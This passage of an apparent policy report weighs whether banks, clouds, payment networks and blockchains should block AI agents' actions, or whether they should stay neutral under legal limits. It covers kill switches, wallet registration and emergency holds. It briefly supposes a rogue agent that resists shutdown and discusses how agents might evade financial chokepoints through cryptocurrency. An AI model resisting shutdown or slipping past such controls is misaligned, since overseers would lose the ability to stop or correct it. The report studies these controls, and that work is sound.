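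Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s to replace telex, which was slow and insecure. They wanted efficiency and did not plan to build a tool of state power. In 1977 it had roughly 500 member firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

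Farrell and Newman argue that a hub like this gives governments two kinds of power. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to learn what others are doing by collecting information from the hub. The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from it. As Lawfare recounts, American agencies used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find organisations funding terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

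Even where a hub exists, a government needs jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that let it use that power. Farrell and Newman found that the United States, together with its allies, could both monitor financial messaging and cut others off from it. The United States could also monitor internet communications, but it had no legal machinery for ordering that other countries be cut off. Concentration likewise makes it technically possible to block AI agents' actions, but doing so might still require new laws.

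Farrell and Newman describe how states coerce each other, but they don't recommend any of this. They expect only a few powers, above all the United States, to be able to coerce others this way. Their article supports Denton's claim that chokepoints work, but it doesn't show that whoever controls them will use them to stop dangerous agents.

### Five measures and "reversible unhobbling"

Denton proposes a financial system with two tiers. People would keep the freedom they have now, while agents would operate under separate rules. Those rules might include:

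- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the APIs through which agents reach financial services;
- limits on what an agent's wallet may pay for, and caps on the number or value of its payments;
- systems that flag unusual payments by agents and refer them for further checks;
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Registration supports the other measures, because a bank can't apply a special cap to an agent's wallet without knowing that an agent controls it. An honest company would probably register its agent, but a criminal would have a strong reason to pass the agent off as a person, and the post doesn't explain how a bank would find out.

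Denton leaves open who should hold these powers. A central bank might control the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators might run the register, and industry standards could cover the APIs. Or a new authority for AI agents could do all of this.

Denton calls the overall approach "reversible unhobbling", which means giving AI systems useful tools that someone can take back. For example, a government that fears agents with bank accounts could allow agents to make small payments, watch what happens, and adjust the limits. If the fears turn out to be exaggerated, it could relax the rules. If it banned them instead, it would lose the benefits and learn little about the risks.

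Others have since made similar proposals. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls for systems that identify agents, tie them to a responsible party and limit what their wallets can do. Davidovic and Tourpe discuss "know your agent" rules, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. Britain's financial conduct regulator also plans a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In September 2026 the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, according to Popowicz (2026) in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) had reported in July that the Bank was exploring kill switches for financial trading. A switch that halts trading differs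 from Denton's controls on agents' wallets, and neither report shows that the Bank has adopted Denton's plan.

### Clouds and separate channels for agents

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about cloud computing. They propose that cloud providers help regulators by securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access. They compare this to aviation, where governments require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases.

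The proposal covers only the few companies that train or run the most advanced models, so it would leave most cloud customers alone. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably use data they already have to tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and to estimate how much computing power the job uses. They wouldn't need to read the customer's code.

The same limited information makes it hard to stop a particular agent. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, but in 2024 a provider could not single out a dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data. To stop one rogue agent, a provider might therefore have to suspend the account of a company that also runs a hospital's booking system. Customers could also split their work between providers or move it abroad, so Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt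 the same rules.

Some of the agent infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose would allow more precise responses. They suggest linking an agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only for a good reason, such as a criminal investigation.

Chan and colleagues also propose "agent channels", separate entrances for agents to a website or payment service. Suppose a malicious message spreads from agent to agent, hijacking each one that reads it. The service could close its agent channel until the outbreak is over, while human customers carry on as normal. To attract agents to the channel, the service could make it faster than the human entrance and allow more requests. A malicious agent might still use the human entrance, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the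 channel would do less good if few agents used it.

At least one product already offers this kind of graduated control. According to Axios, the "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

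### Could agents escape into cryptocurrency?

One objection to financial controls is that an agent doesn't need a bank, because it can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds without showing an identity document. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that x402, a protocol for paying websites in stablecoins, handled over 150 million payments in its first nine months. They totaled about $50 million, an average of around 33 cents each.

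Denton replies that an agent will usually have to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money to hire people or buy equipment, so exchanges are chokepoints. Denton also expects hubs such as large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to form within cryptocurrency, because networks of all kinds tend to concentrate.

History partly supports this reply. In the 1990s many people believed that the internet was too decentralised for governments to control. Farrell and Newman describe how it became steadily more centralised, and by the 2010s about 300 cables carried 97% of the internet traffic between continents. Ethereum has also become more centralised, with two builders assembling most of its blocks.

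But the reply depends on what the agent wants to buy. If a seller of computing power accepts stablecoins, the agent doesn't need an exchange. The seller may use one later, but by then the agent has its computing power. The stablecoin's issuer might still freeze the wallet in time, but not if the agent has already switched to a token that nobody can freeze. The small sums that have passed through x402 are consistent with Denton's claim about the present. Denton makes no firm prediction about the future and says that cryptocurrency's potential for decentralisation "should not be dismissed".

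### The factual claims behind the case

The case for blocking depends on three testable claims: filters work, they stay narrow, and people can withdraw them.

A filter works if it stops harmful activity or makes it much harder, rather than moving it to another service. Denton's standard of "adequate frictions" is modest, but friction hinders an agent more if it needs a thousand payments than if it needs one. The filter must also avoid creating new dangers. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed kill switch could be a single point of failure, or that an attacker could trigger it to shut down legitimate payments. They recommend spreading control among several parties and responding in stages.

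American banks' restrictions on AI agents already raise the practical question of whether filters will stay narrow. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though some services can still read account data with the customer's permission. Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase have announced restrictions too. The banks are reasonably concerned about who would be liable for an agent's payments. But American lenders have also told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. Such transfers are lawful and good for the customer, and a bank that blocks all agents for safety reasons also stops them from moving these deposits elsewhere.

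Denton's term covers two kinds of withdrawal. Taking access away from one agent, or giving it back, may require only a change to a setting. Removing the whole system of registration and controls is harder once many companies have built their services around it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic. The protocol doesn't check whether that information is true. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A more secure version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until many others have switched. Financial controls on agents could be similarly hard to remove, since they would sit at hubs that companies already find difficult to leave.

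## The case for keeping shared infrastructure neutral

Opponents of blocking mostly accept that some agents will do harm, but they object to having a bank, a card network or a blockchain decide what counts as harmful. In their view, these services should carry all lawful activity on equal terms and leave unlawful activity to the police, the courts and the parties to a transaction. Their arguments come from network engineering, cryptocurrency, free-speech law and civil-liberties campaigns, and someone could accept one of them while rejecting the others.

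### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which jobs a computer network should do and which it should leave to the programs that use it. They argued that the network can't do a job for an application if only the application knows enough to do it completely and correctly. At best, the network can do part of the job to improve performance.

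The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. A disk fault, software bug, memory error or network error could damage the file on the way. A perfectly reliable network prevents only the last of these, so the copying program still has to check the result. It can compare checksums, which are short numbers calculated from the file's contents, at the two ends and send the file again if they differ. With this check in place, a more reliable network means fewer retries but doesn't make the final copy more accurate.

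A network at MIT checked data on each hop between gateways, but nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. Programmers knew about the checks and assumed that their files were safe. Then one faulty gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. It corrupted some of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

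Judging whether an agent's action is harmful also seems to require knowledge that the endpoints have and a card network mostly lacks. Saltzer and colleagues add that a function in a shared layer burdens every application, including those that don't need it.

File transfer is an imperfect analogy for phishing, because both ends of a transfer want the file to arrive intact, whereas a phisher would rather nobody checked the message. The victim does want a check, so end-to-end reasoning fits well with filtering by the victim's email provider. The reasoning also allows some safeguards inside the network. Saltzer and colleagues accept that a network might encrypt all traffic to stop a misbehaving user from leaking information, and they call their argument a guideline.

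Later writers turned this engineering claim into a political one. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, describes a version in which decisions about content belong with users and applications at the edges of the internet. Broadband companies in the middle should not discriminate between kinds of content, and governments should not make them do so. The political claim is that the middle of the network shouldn't have the power to make these decisions even if, contrary to the engineering claim, it could make them well. A much better classifier would weaken the engineering claim but might strengthen the political one, since Balkin expects governments to be more tempted to take over a filter that works.

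The engineering argument for neutrality is much weaker against model providers filtering AI agents' actions than against card networks or Ethereum validators doing so, because model providers can read an agent's instructions.

### Credible neutrality

In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin discusses what lets users trust a mechanism. Mechanisms are systems, such as auctions, elections and blockchains, that turn many people's inputs into a decision. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. A rule that pays 2 ether to whoever mines a block is credibly neutral, but a rule that pays Bob 1,000 coins for being a good programmer isn't, even if Bob deserves the money.

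People must also be able to see that everyone else recognises the rules as fair. Otherwise they may worry that others will abandon the system, which would make it risky to build a business on it.

Buterin gives four rules for building such a mechanism. A discretionary blocklist, to which an operator can add anyone it considers harmful, breaks all of them:

- *Don't write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.* A blocklist is a list of specific people.
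- *Make the rules public and let anyone verify that the mechanism follows them.* If the rule is only that the operator must think an agent harmful, outsiders have nothing to verify.
- *Keep it simple.* A mechanism with fifty adjustable settings has many places to hide a favour or a grudge, and an operator with full discretion has even more room.
- *Don't change it too often.* People who write a lasting rule can't foresee exactly whom it will help or hurt. People who can revise it every week can aim it at their current enemies.

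By these standards, a published sanctions list that software applies automatically is better than a private one. Anyone can read the list and check whether a relay followed it. But it still names particular people, and a government can change it at any time.

Credible neutrality allows some filtering. Buterin's example of a neutral rule hides any post that five people flag. A cap on the size of every agent's payments would probably qualify too. Neutral rules can still be abused, since five people can easily agree to flag an opponent's posts. Buterin accepts that a credibly neutral mechanism can be terrible, and he rejects the idea that people should act only when they can be completely neutral. If no neutral solution exists yet, an imperfect one may be acceptable for a while, ideally with a time limit or an easy way for users to leave.

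Ethereum's developers apply a similar principle when they choose what to add to the protocol. The Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) grades 62 proposals for Hegotá, an upgrade planned to follow Glamsterdam. The Foundation's protocol group, about 60 researchers and engineers, favoured declining 28 of them. Its possible grounds for declining a proposal include security risks, breaking existing software, and whether the proposal "introduces an intermediary or chokepoint".

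None of the notes on individual rejected proposals cites chokepoints as a reason, so it is hard to say how much they influenced the rejections. The principle is clearer in what the group wants to build. One of its two "must ship" proposals would create inclusion lists, which let users get transactions into a block without relying on centralised builders. All seven grades for it were the highest possible. The group also opposed adding a particular method of private payment to the protocol, partly because it wanted different methods to keep competing. These grades are the group's opinion and don't bind anyone, but they show that some of Ethereum's main developers consider a new chokepoint a defect regardless of who would control it.

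### Collateral censorship and the asymmetry of payoffs

A company that runs infrastructure may be held liable for what its customers do, a risk that a protocol's designers mostly avoid. Balkin defines collateral censorship as a state controlling one party's speech by threatening another party that carries it. A newspaper threatened over a reporter's article has some reason to defend it, because the article is part of what the newspaper sells, but a web host with a million customers has little reason to defend any one of them.

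*Censorship by Proxy* (Kreimer, 2006) explains why operators have a financial incentive to refuse doubtful customers. One more customer brings in little revenue, while the penalty for serving the wrong one can be large. Dropping a doubtful website is almost always cheaper than hiring a lawyer to find out whether it is legal. Suppose an operator earns *r* from a customer, and carrying that customer has a probability *q* of leading to a penalty *L*. If the operator can't cheaply find out more, it is better off financially refusing the customer whenever *qL* is greater than *r*.

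For example, suppose a payment company has 10,000 customers who run AI agents in a region with a reputation for fraud, and it earns $10 a year from each. Two of these customers are criminals, and the company will be fined $100,000 for each criminal it serves. Investigating a customer costs $30 and always reveals whether they are a criminal.

| Choice | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | $100,000 | $200,000 in fines | Loses $100,000 |
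| Investigate everyone and drop the two criminals | About $100,000 | $300,000 in checks | Loses about $200,000 |
| Drop the whole group | $0 | $0 | Breaks even |

The company drops all 10,000 customers. If the service was worth $500 a year more to each of the 9,998 lawful customers than they paid for it, together they lose about $5 million. If the fines match the harm the two criminals would have done, dropping the group prevents $200,000 of harm. So the company has made the choice that is cheapest for itself but very expensive for everybody else, and it didn't need to be prejudiced or careless to do so.

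The asymmetry may be worse for agents, because a facilitator's earnings from a typical x402 payment are tiny compared with a sanctions fine. Crude rules also make caution less expensive for companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes how PayPal and Venmo froze the account of an American who taught Persian poetry online. EFF blames a highly risk-averse reading of US sanctions on Iran.

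Kreimer adds that operators often block more than the item that worried them, because it is easier to block a whole website than to find the offending page. Their customers then avoid anything that might get them cut off. Few people notice any of this, since neither the sender nor the receiver may ever learn that an operator blocked a message.

Balkin compares the result to the licensing of printing presses in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Under a licensing system, delay hurts the person who wants to publish, because they have to wait until an official handles the request. A blocked agent's owner also has to wait. The previous section's argument for letting operators act before a court does is therefore weaker if the owner has to wait weeks for a review.

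But collateral censorship is mainly an argument against the penalty. If the company in the example faced a fine only after ignoring a court order, it would serve all 10,000 customers. In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, Felix Wu notes that the law often limits an intermediary's liability for what it carries, and he thinks this is right. However, a company with no liability may ignore harm it could easily have stopped. Some of the scholars Kreimer criticises wanted internet providers to face liability because the wrongdoers were hard to reach, and wrongdoers will sometimes be hard to reach in cases involving agents too.

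### The cost of exclusion

Infrastructure companies can also do more damage with a single mistake than a website can. Techdirt (2021) contrasts losing a Facebook post, which its author could in principle publish elsewhere, with losing Cloudflare's services and going offline.

In December 2022, EFF and other civil-liberties groups launched Protect the Stack's joint statement, *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, whose signatories include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It argues that infrastructure companies should not police content, with rare exceptions. One reason is that their tools are imprecise. Amazon's cloud service could only cut off a whole site or account, while Twitter could remove a single tweet. Another is that many of these companies have no direct contact with the people they affect, so they can't warn them or hear an appeal. Someone who clicks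 a dead link can't easily tell whether the owner removed the page or a company blocked it.

Protect the Stack also observes that users are in effect subject to the terms of every company between them and their audience. So is an agent's owner. If an agent needs a model, a cloud, a domain registrar, an email service and a payment card, any of five companies can stop its work. If each company wrongly refuses 1% of lawful projects, independently of the others, about 4.9% of lawful projects (1 − 0.99⁵) will lose at least one service they need.

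The mistakes probably cluster on the same people. Rainey Reitman, who wrote a 2026 book about people cut off from payments, told the podcast Lock and Code that customers would lose Venmo, then PayPal, which owns it, and then a Chase bank account. When mistakes cluster, fewer people suffer, but those who do can lose all their accounts at once and may have nowhere else to go. FIRE, an American free-speech group, points out that a few companies dominate online payments and that smaller ones are bound by their agreements with Visa and Mastercard.

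How much exclusion costs depends on the service, and EFF has changed its mind about where to draw the line. In 2022 Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for harassment campaigns against trans people. EFF criticised this at first as a decision by an infrastructure company. Then the forum came back online with a free bot-detection tool, at the price of slightly slower pages and an occasional captcha. In a correction, EFF (2022) sorted services by how badly people need them:

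- Undersea cables, internet exchange points and basic protocols often have no meaningful substitute.
- Payment processors, app stores and the authorities that issue websites' security certificates are "pretty much" infrastructure, because most people lack the skill or money to do without them.
- Delivery networks and security services such as Cloudflare's are useful but usually replaceable, so EFF no longer thinks they should claim the status of infrastructure.

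By this standard, a bank has a stronger duty to be neutral than a model provider whose customers can switch to a competitor. But blocking also works best at services people can't replace, because a phisher can switch services as easily as a wrongly blocked user can. The argument from exclusion is therefore strongest against the most effective filters, and accepting it means giving up some protection.

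These groups were also writing mainly about speech. When a cloud provider suspends a server for attacking other computers, their points about blunt tools and missing appeals still apply, but the worry about suppressing unpopular views mostly doesn't, because the provider isn't judging anybody's opinions.

### Known harm, and agents without rights

Much of the case for neutrality assumes that the operator doesn't know whether a customer is doing harm, but sometimes it does. Suppose a bank tells a cloud company that one of its servers is hosting a fake login page, and the company confirms it. If the company stays neutral, it is knowingly helping someone steal from the bank's customers. EFF acknowledges that serving one party can enable harm to others, and says it has no simple solution.

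The arguments about censorship also assume that somebody's rights are at stake, which is less obvious when the customer is an AI agent. Salib argues that AI systems have no constitutional rights and that their outputs are not the speech of their makers or users. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute considers a campaign operative who uses a swarm of agents to write and post thousands of messages. The essay would not count the operative as the speaker if the operative contributes nothing to any particular message and can't predict what the agents will write. And when an agent rents a server or transfers money, that action often isn't speech.

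Defenders of neutrality can reply that agents work for people. If a filter stops an agent from booking a flight or collecting data for a newspaper, a traveller or a journalist bears the loss, whatever the software's legal status. This argument doesn't depend on free speech, since people also have an interest in being able to shop and do research.

An American appeals court took a similar view of agents in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes them calling the agent "a tool, not a person, for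 statutory purposes". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU had warned in a brief that Amazon's reading of the law would also threaten journalists and researchers, who use similar tools to study online platforms.

The ruling in the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns only who "accesses" a computer under anti-hacking laws, and it doesn't oblige any company to serve an agent. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site. ZwillGen reports that the court noted there was almost no case law on who is responsible for an agent's actions. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, another judge, in a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, was willing to consider users' right to receive a chatbot's output but not yet to call that output speech.

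The reply fits a shopping assistant well but hardly fits the agent Denton worries about, which resists shutdown and no longer does what any person wants. Blocking that agent harms no one's lawful project unless the agent shares an account or server with someone who has one.

The reply also doesn't justify serving a customer the operator knows is a thief, and few defenders of neutrality would argue for that. Balkin wants payment companies to be open to everyone, much as a hotel must be, but would let them turn away illegal enterprises. It is hard to decide who gets to call an enterprise illegal when no court has ruled.

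## The case for narrow filters under fixed legal limits

A middle position would let some operators refuse some actions, but only under rules that no operator can write or change alone. Most people would judge a bank that blocks a payment under a court order differently from a validator that drops a payment it dislikes, though both are filtering. Its supporters therefore ask which layer is filtering, who authorised the refusal, and whether the agent's owner agreed to it.

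### Which layer filters

Services that deal with customers would do the filtering, and the network underneath would carry everything valid. An exchange can ask its customer about a suspicious payment, but an Ethereum validator usually has no customer to ask.

A month after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, Seira (2022), in *Base Layer Neutrality*, argued that American sanctions law doesn't require builders, relays or validators to screen transactions. The paper sets out the position of the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry body, and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, so both had a stake in the conclusion. The main arguments are:

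1. Americans must block a sanctioned person's property if it is in their "possession" or "control". A validator never holds the tokens whose movements it records.
2. Leaving a transaction out of a block doesn't block the property, because another participant anywhere in the world can include it later.
3. The rules against transferring such property cover acts that change someone's legal rights to it. OFAC hasn't historically applied them to the running of basic infrastructure such as the telephone network.
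4. Federal law stops OFAC from regulating the export of information, and a block is arguably just information.

The second argument is weaker if a few firms assemble most blocks, as on Ethereum, because each refusal then has more effect. OFAC's October 2021 guidance is also a problem for the paper's argument. It encouraged all companies in the industry, expressly including miners, whose role in Bitcoin is roughly that of validators in Ethereum, to adopt compliance programmes that generally include screening against OFAC's list. Seira replies that the guidance lacks the force of law and doesn't demand any specific procedure. That is a reasonable reading, but civil liability for sanctions violations is strict, so a cautious operator might still screen. Validators may also choose to filter even if they have no duty to.

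The CLARITY Act, an American cryptocurrency bill, would write a version of this split into law. It would impose sanctions duties on American-run "front ends", the websites and apps through which people use a blockchain protocol, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The CLARITY Act Cracks Down on Illicit Finance*. The National Sheriffs' Association's *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) objects that criminals could exploit the bill's exemptions from identity checks and sanctions rules for some participants in decentralised finance. Transparency International U.S.'s *Illicit Finance Gaps in the CLARITY Act* (2026) also finds gaps, but recommends matching the duties to each business's risk and capability and not imposing them on neutral software development.

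The sheriffs' worry is more serious when the user is an AI agent. A front end mostly helps people who can't write code, but a capable agent can write its own code and send its transaction straight to the network. A filter on front ends might therefore screen many humans but miss these agents, though exchanges and stablecoin issuers could still catch some of them.

### Who authorised the refusal

A person whose transaction is blocked can challenge a court order or a published legal list, but may have nothing to challenge if the block was at a firm's discretion. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, says in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes tokens only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. It presents this policy as protection against "arbitrary or politically motivated interference". Its larger rival Tether grants some police requests without a court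 order, according to ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*.

Legal authority doesn't prevent mistakes, though. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, reports that in March 2026 Circle froze 16 wallets in connection with a sealed American civil case, and later unfroze five after people in the crypto community raised concerns. Outsiders couldn't check the grounds for the freeze because the case was sealed, and a court order is a much better safeguard if the people it affects can read it.

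### Whether the owner agreed

An operator can enforce a spending cap chosen by the agent's owner without judging anyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a similar control, which requires an agent to get its principal's explicit approval before an irreversible or high-value transaction.

A block that the owner never chose needs more justification. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be entitled to use online services through agents they authorise. Platforms that restrict these agents would have to point to concrete or reasonably expected harms. In return, agents would have to disclose whom they work for and why.

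But companies can easily get consent without offering a real choice. A bank could ban payments to new suppliers in its standard terms, and customers who need an account would sign. EU law rules this out for internet access, where a provider's contract can't limit the customer's right to use the services and applications of their choice. For agents, one sensible test would be whether the owner can remove the restriction without losing the account. Relying on the owner's consent also doesn't help when the owner is a criminal.

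### Legal models for limiting a filter

Civil-society groups wrote the *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability* (2015) as a nonbinding model for laws on when internet companies must restrict their users' content. Under the principles, no law should force a company to restrict content until an independent court has found it unlawful. The court's order must identify the content, include evidence of its legal basis and, where applicable, say how long the restriction lasts. Users should get a hearing beforehand and a right of appeal. Companies and governments should publish reports on what they restricted or asked others to restrict.

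The principles also forbid governments from pressuring companies into "voluntary" restrictions, which would rule out much jawboning. Companies may still enforce their own policies, but they should publish them and let users request a review. Stanford CIS (2015), a research centre on internet law, called the court-order rule "an extreme position" because it conflicts with the growing use of administrative bodies to enforce such restrictions. The OFAC list would break that rule, since no judge approves a listing in advance.

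The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2120* (2015) is binding, but it covers only companies that provide internet access. They must treat all traffic equally, apart from reasonable technical management, and may block particular content or services for only three purposes:

- to obey the law, including orders from courts and public authorities;
- to protect the security of the network, the services on it or users' devices;
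- to prevent congestion, or to relieve it when it is exceptional or temporary.

The security exception would probably let a provider stop an agent that was spreading malware without waiting for a court, but the block may last "only for as long as necessary". A provider couldn't block an agent merely because its owner was unpopular.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) gives online intermediaries different duties depending on their layer. A company that only transmits data isn't liable for it, provided it doesn't start the transmission, choose the receiver or alter the contents. A hosting company can become liable if it knows about something illegal and fails to act quickly. Governments can't require either to monitor everything. A company doesn't lose its protection just because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith, so it has one less reason to avoid looking.

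A hosting company that suspends an account must explain why by the day the suspension starts. The explanation must include the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether software was used in the decision, and how to contest it. The company doesn't have to give this explanation to senders of deceptive bulk advertising. Online platforms above a certain size must also run a free complaints system that stays open for at least six months after the decision, and they can't use software alone to decide complaints. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't impose a binding settlement.

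These rules would help a florist whose hacked website hosted a phishing page, but they fit other layers poorly. The Act is about content, and a bank that declines an agent's payment isn't moderating content. How the Act applies to AI models is also unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. It is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

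### Safeguards for filters on agents

These models suggest five safeguards for filters on AI agents. Only some have counterparts in proposals about agents, and the rest are drawn by analogy from rules written for speech and internet access.

| Safeguard | Older model | Closest proposal for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of harms | The EU's open internet exceptions | Restrictions justified by concrete or expected harms (*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*), a looser test |
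| Notice with reasons | Digital Services Act | Platforms disclose how they treat agents (same paper), but this isn't notice of each refusal |
| Appeal | Manila Principles, Digital Services Act | Named arbitrators for disputes over agents' agreements (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*), not over an operator's refusal |
| Expiry date | Manila Principles, open internet rules | By analogy only |
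| Published counts of refusals | Manila Principles, Digital Services Act | By analogy only |

Suppose a payment company suspends a bookshop's purchasing agent for making forty small payments to new suppliers in an hour. With all five safeguards in place, the company could do this only if the pattern suggested a harm on the list, such as payment fraud. The bookshop would learn the reason that day and could explain to a human reviewer that it was stocking up for Christmas. If the company did nothing further, the suspension would lapse after, say, three days. The company's annual report would count the suspension among the refusals it reversed, so outsiders could compare the company's record with its competitors'.

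Notifying customers of a block has two practical problems. A fraudster could use a detailed explanation to avoid the filter, so the company might have to name the harm without revealing what triggered the block. Some operators also don't know whom to notify. For example, an x402 facilitator may have only a wallet address. Even the Digital Services Act requires an explanation only when the company has the customer's contact details.

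### Do closed lists stay closed?

Once software checks every payment against a list, adding an entry takes almost no effort. Seira recounts how the OFAC list has already expanded from people to code. In 2018 OFAC added its first blockchain addresses, which were Bitcoin addresses controlled by Iranian nationals. In May 2022 it sanctioned Blender.io, a company-like service that took custody of users' coins and mixed them to obscure their origin. Three months later it listed the address of the Tornado Cash program, and a group of plaintiffs soon challenged the listing in court. OFAC relied on existing powers each time, so Congress didn't have to vote.

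Europe's three exceptions can also expand even if nobody adds a fourth. The first covers any valid law, so every new blocking law adds to what internet providers must block. The rules may change too. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act, which would incorporate the open internet rules, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Today, the European Commission published a proposal for a Regulation* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *EU's Digital Networks Act Leaves Big Tech Untouched, Sparks Net Neutrality Concerns* reports a complaint by the digital-rights group epicenter.works that the proposal drops 18 of the current regulation's 19 recitals on open internet access. Recitals are introductory passages that guide courts in interpreting a law, and one of the current ones calls for strict interpretation of the exceptions.

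Supporters of closed lists can reply that a legislature adds a harm in public, after a debate, while a company with full discretion can add one overnight. They can also propose that each entry expire unless lawmakers renew it. But renewal can become routine. The American national emergency behind the cyber sanctions lapses unless the president renews it each year, and it has continued since 2015.

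The OFAC and European examples suggest that it matters who can amend a list, though they don't show how often lists grow. A short list of harms that only a legislature can extend would probably be harder to lengthen than a list of names that an agency maintains.

### Can legal process keep up with automated attacks?

On 1 April 2026, hackers linked to North Korea stole $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange. They converted the money into USDC before moving it to another blockchain (Kubinec, 2026, *Tether extends $127.5 million in funding to crypto platform Drift*). Tens of millions of dollars passed through Circle's transfer system over several hours of the American working day, according to Unchained's *Circle Faces Backlash for Failing to Freeze Stolen USDC*. Circle could have frozen the tokens but had no order to do so. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, reportedly said that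 freezing funds at the company's discretion would create a "moral quandary".

Smaller victims have the same problem. A Milwaukee County detective told ICIJ about more than a dozen cases in which either Circle declined a police request or a court order came too late. The thieves were apparently ordinary scammers and hackers. An AI agent that split the money among hundreds of wallets would leave even less time to act.

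Circle admits that the law is too slow and wants a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that act quickly. It also suggests that protocols build in circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, which halt activity under preset conditions. For example, a protocol could pause all withdrawals once they exceed a set amount in an hour. Nobody would have to identify thieves, but honest customers would also be unable to withdraw their money.

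Another reply is to allow a short emergency hold with a review afterwards. The *Manila Principles on Intermediary Liability* allow something like this in exceptional circumstances, when a restriction can come before the hearing as long as a review follows "as soon as practicable". The exception only postpones the hearing, and a government still needs a court order to compel a restriction.

The CLARITY Act's proposed hold is much broader. According to TRM Labs' *What's Actually in CLARITY*, an exchange or stablecoin issuer could pause a suspicious transaction for 30 days, and a written request from law enforcement could extend this to 180. The bill's definition of such a request, given in the law firm Croke Fairchild's commentary *CLARITY* (2026), doesn't mention a judge. It requires an authorised official to identify a specific wallet, account or transaction that they reasonably suspect is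 linked to illicit activity, say what they want done, and name a contact.

The hold isn't law. The bill failed a key Senate vote on 15 September 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The vote on taking up the bill was 49 to 50, and the bill was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026).

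A power like this would have let Circle pause the Drift money without waiting for a court. But 180 days is long enough for a small business to fail. The bill would also protect companies from civil liability for holds. This strengthens the incentive Kreimer described to refuse doubtful customers, because a company would face few consequences for a wrongful hold but could still get in trouble for missing a theft. A hold that better fits the middle position might last 72 hours, lapse unless a court extended it, and leave the company liable for careless mistakes.

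Reviews also take staff. If a network carries a million agent payments a day, holds one in a thousand, and each hold takes a person half an hour to review, it needs about 63 full-time reviewers. If traffic grows tenfold, it needs ten times as many. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledges a similar limit on its own cancellation periods, which work "only at human speed". Emergency holds are therefore more practical for a rare $10 million transfer than for a stream of 33-cent payments, which an operator would probably have to cap by a general rule or let through.

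## How sanctions filtering spread and declined on Ethereum

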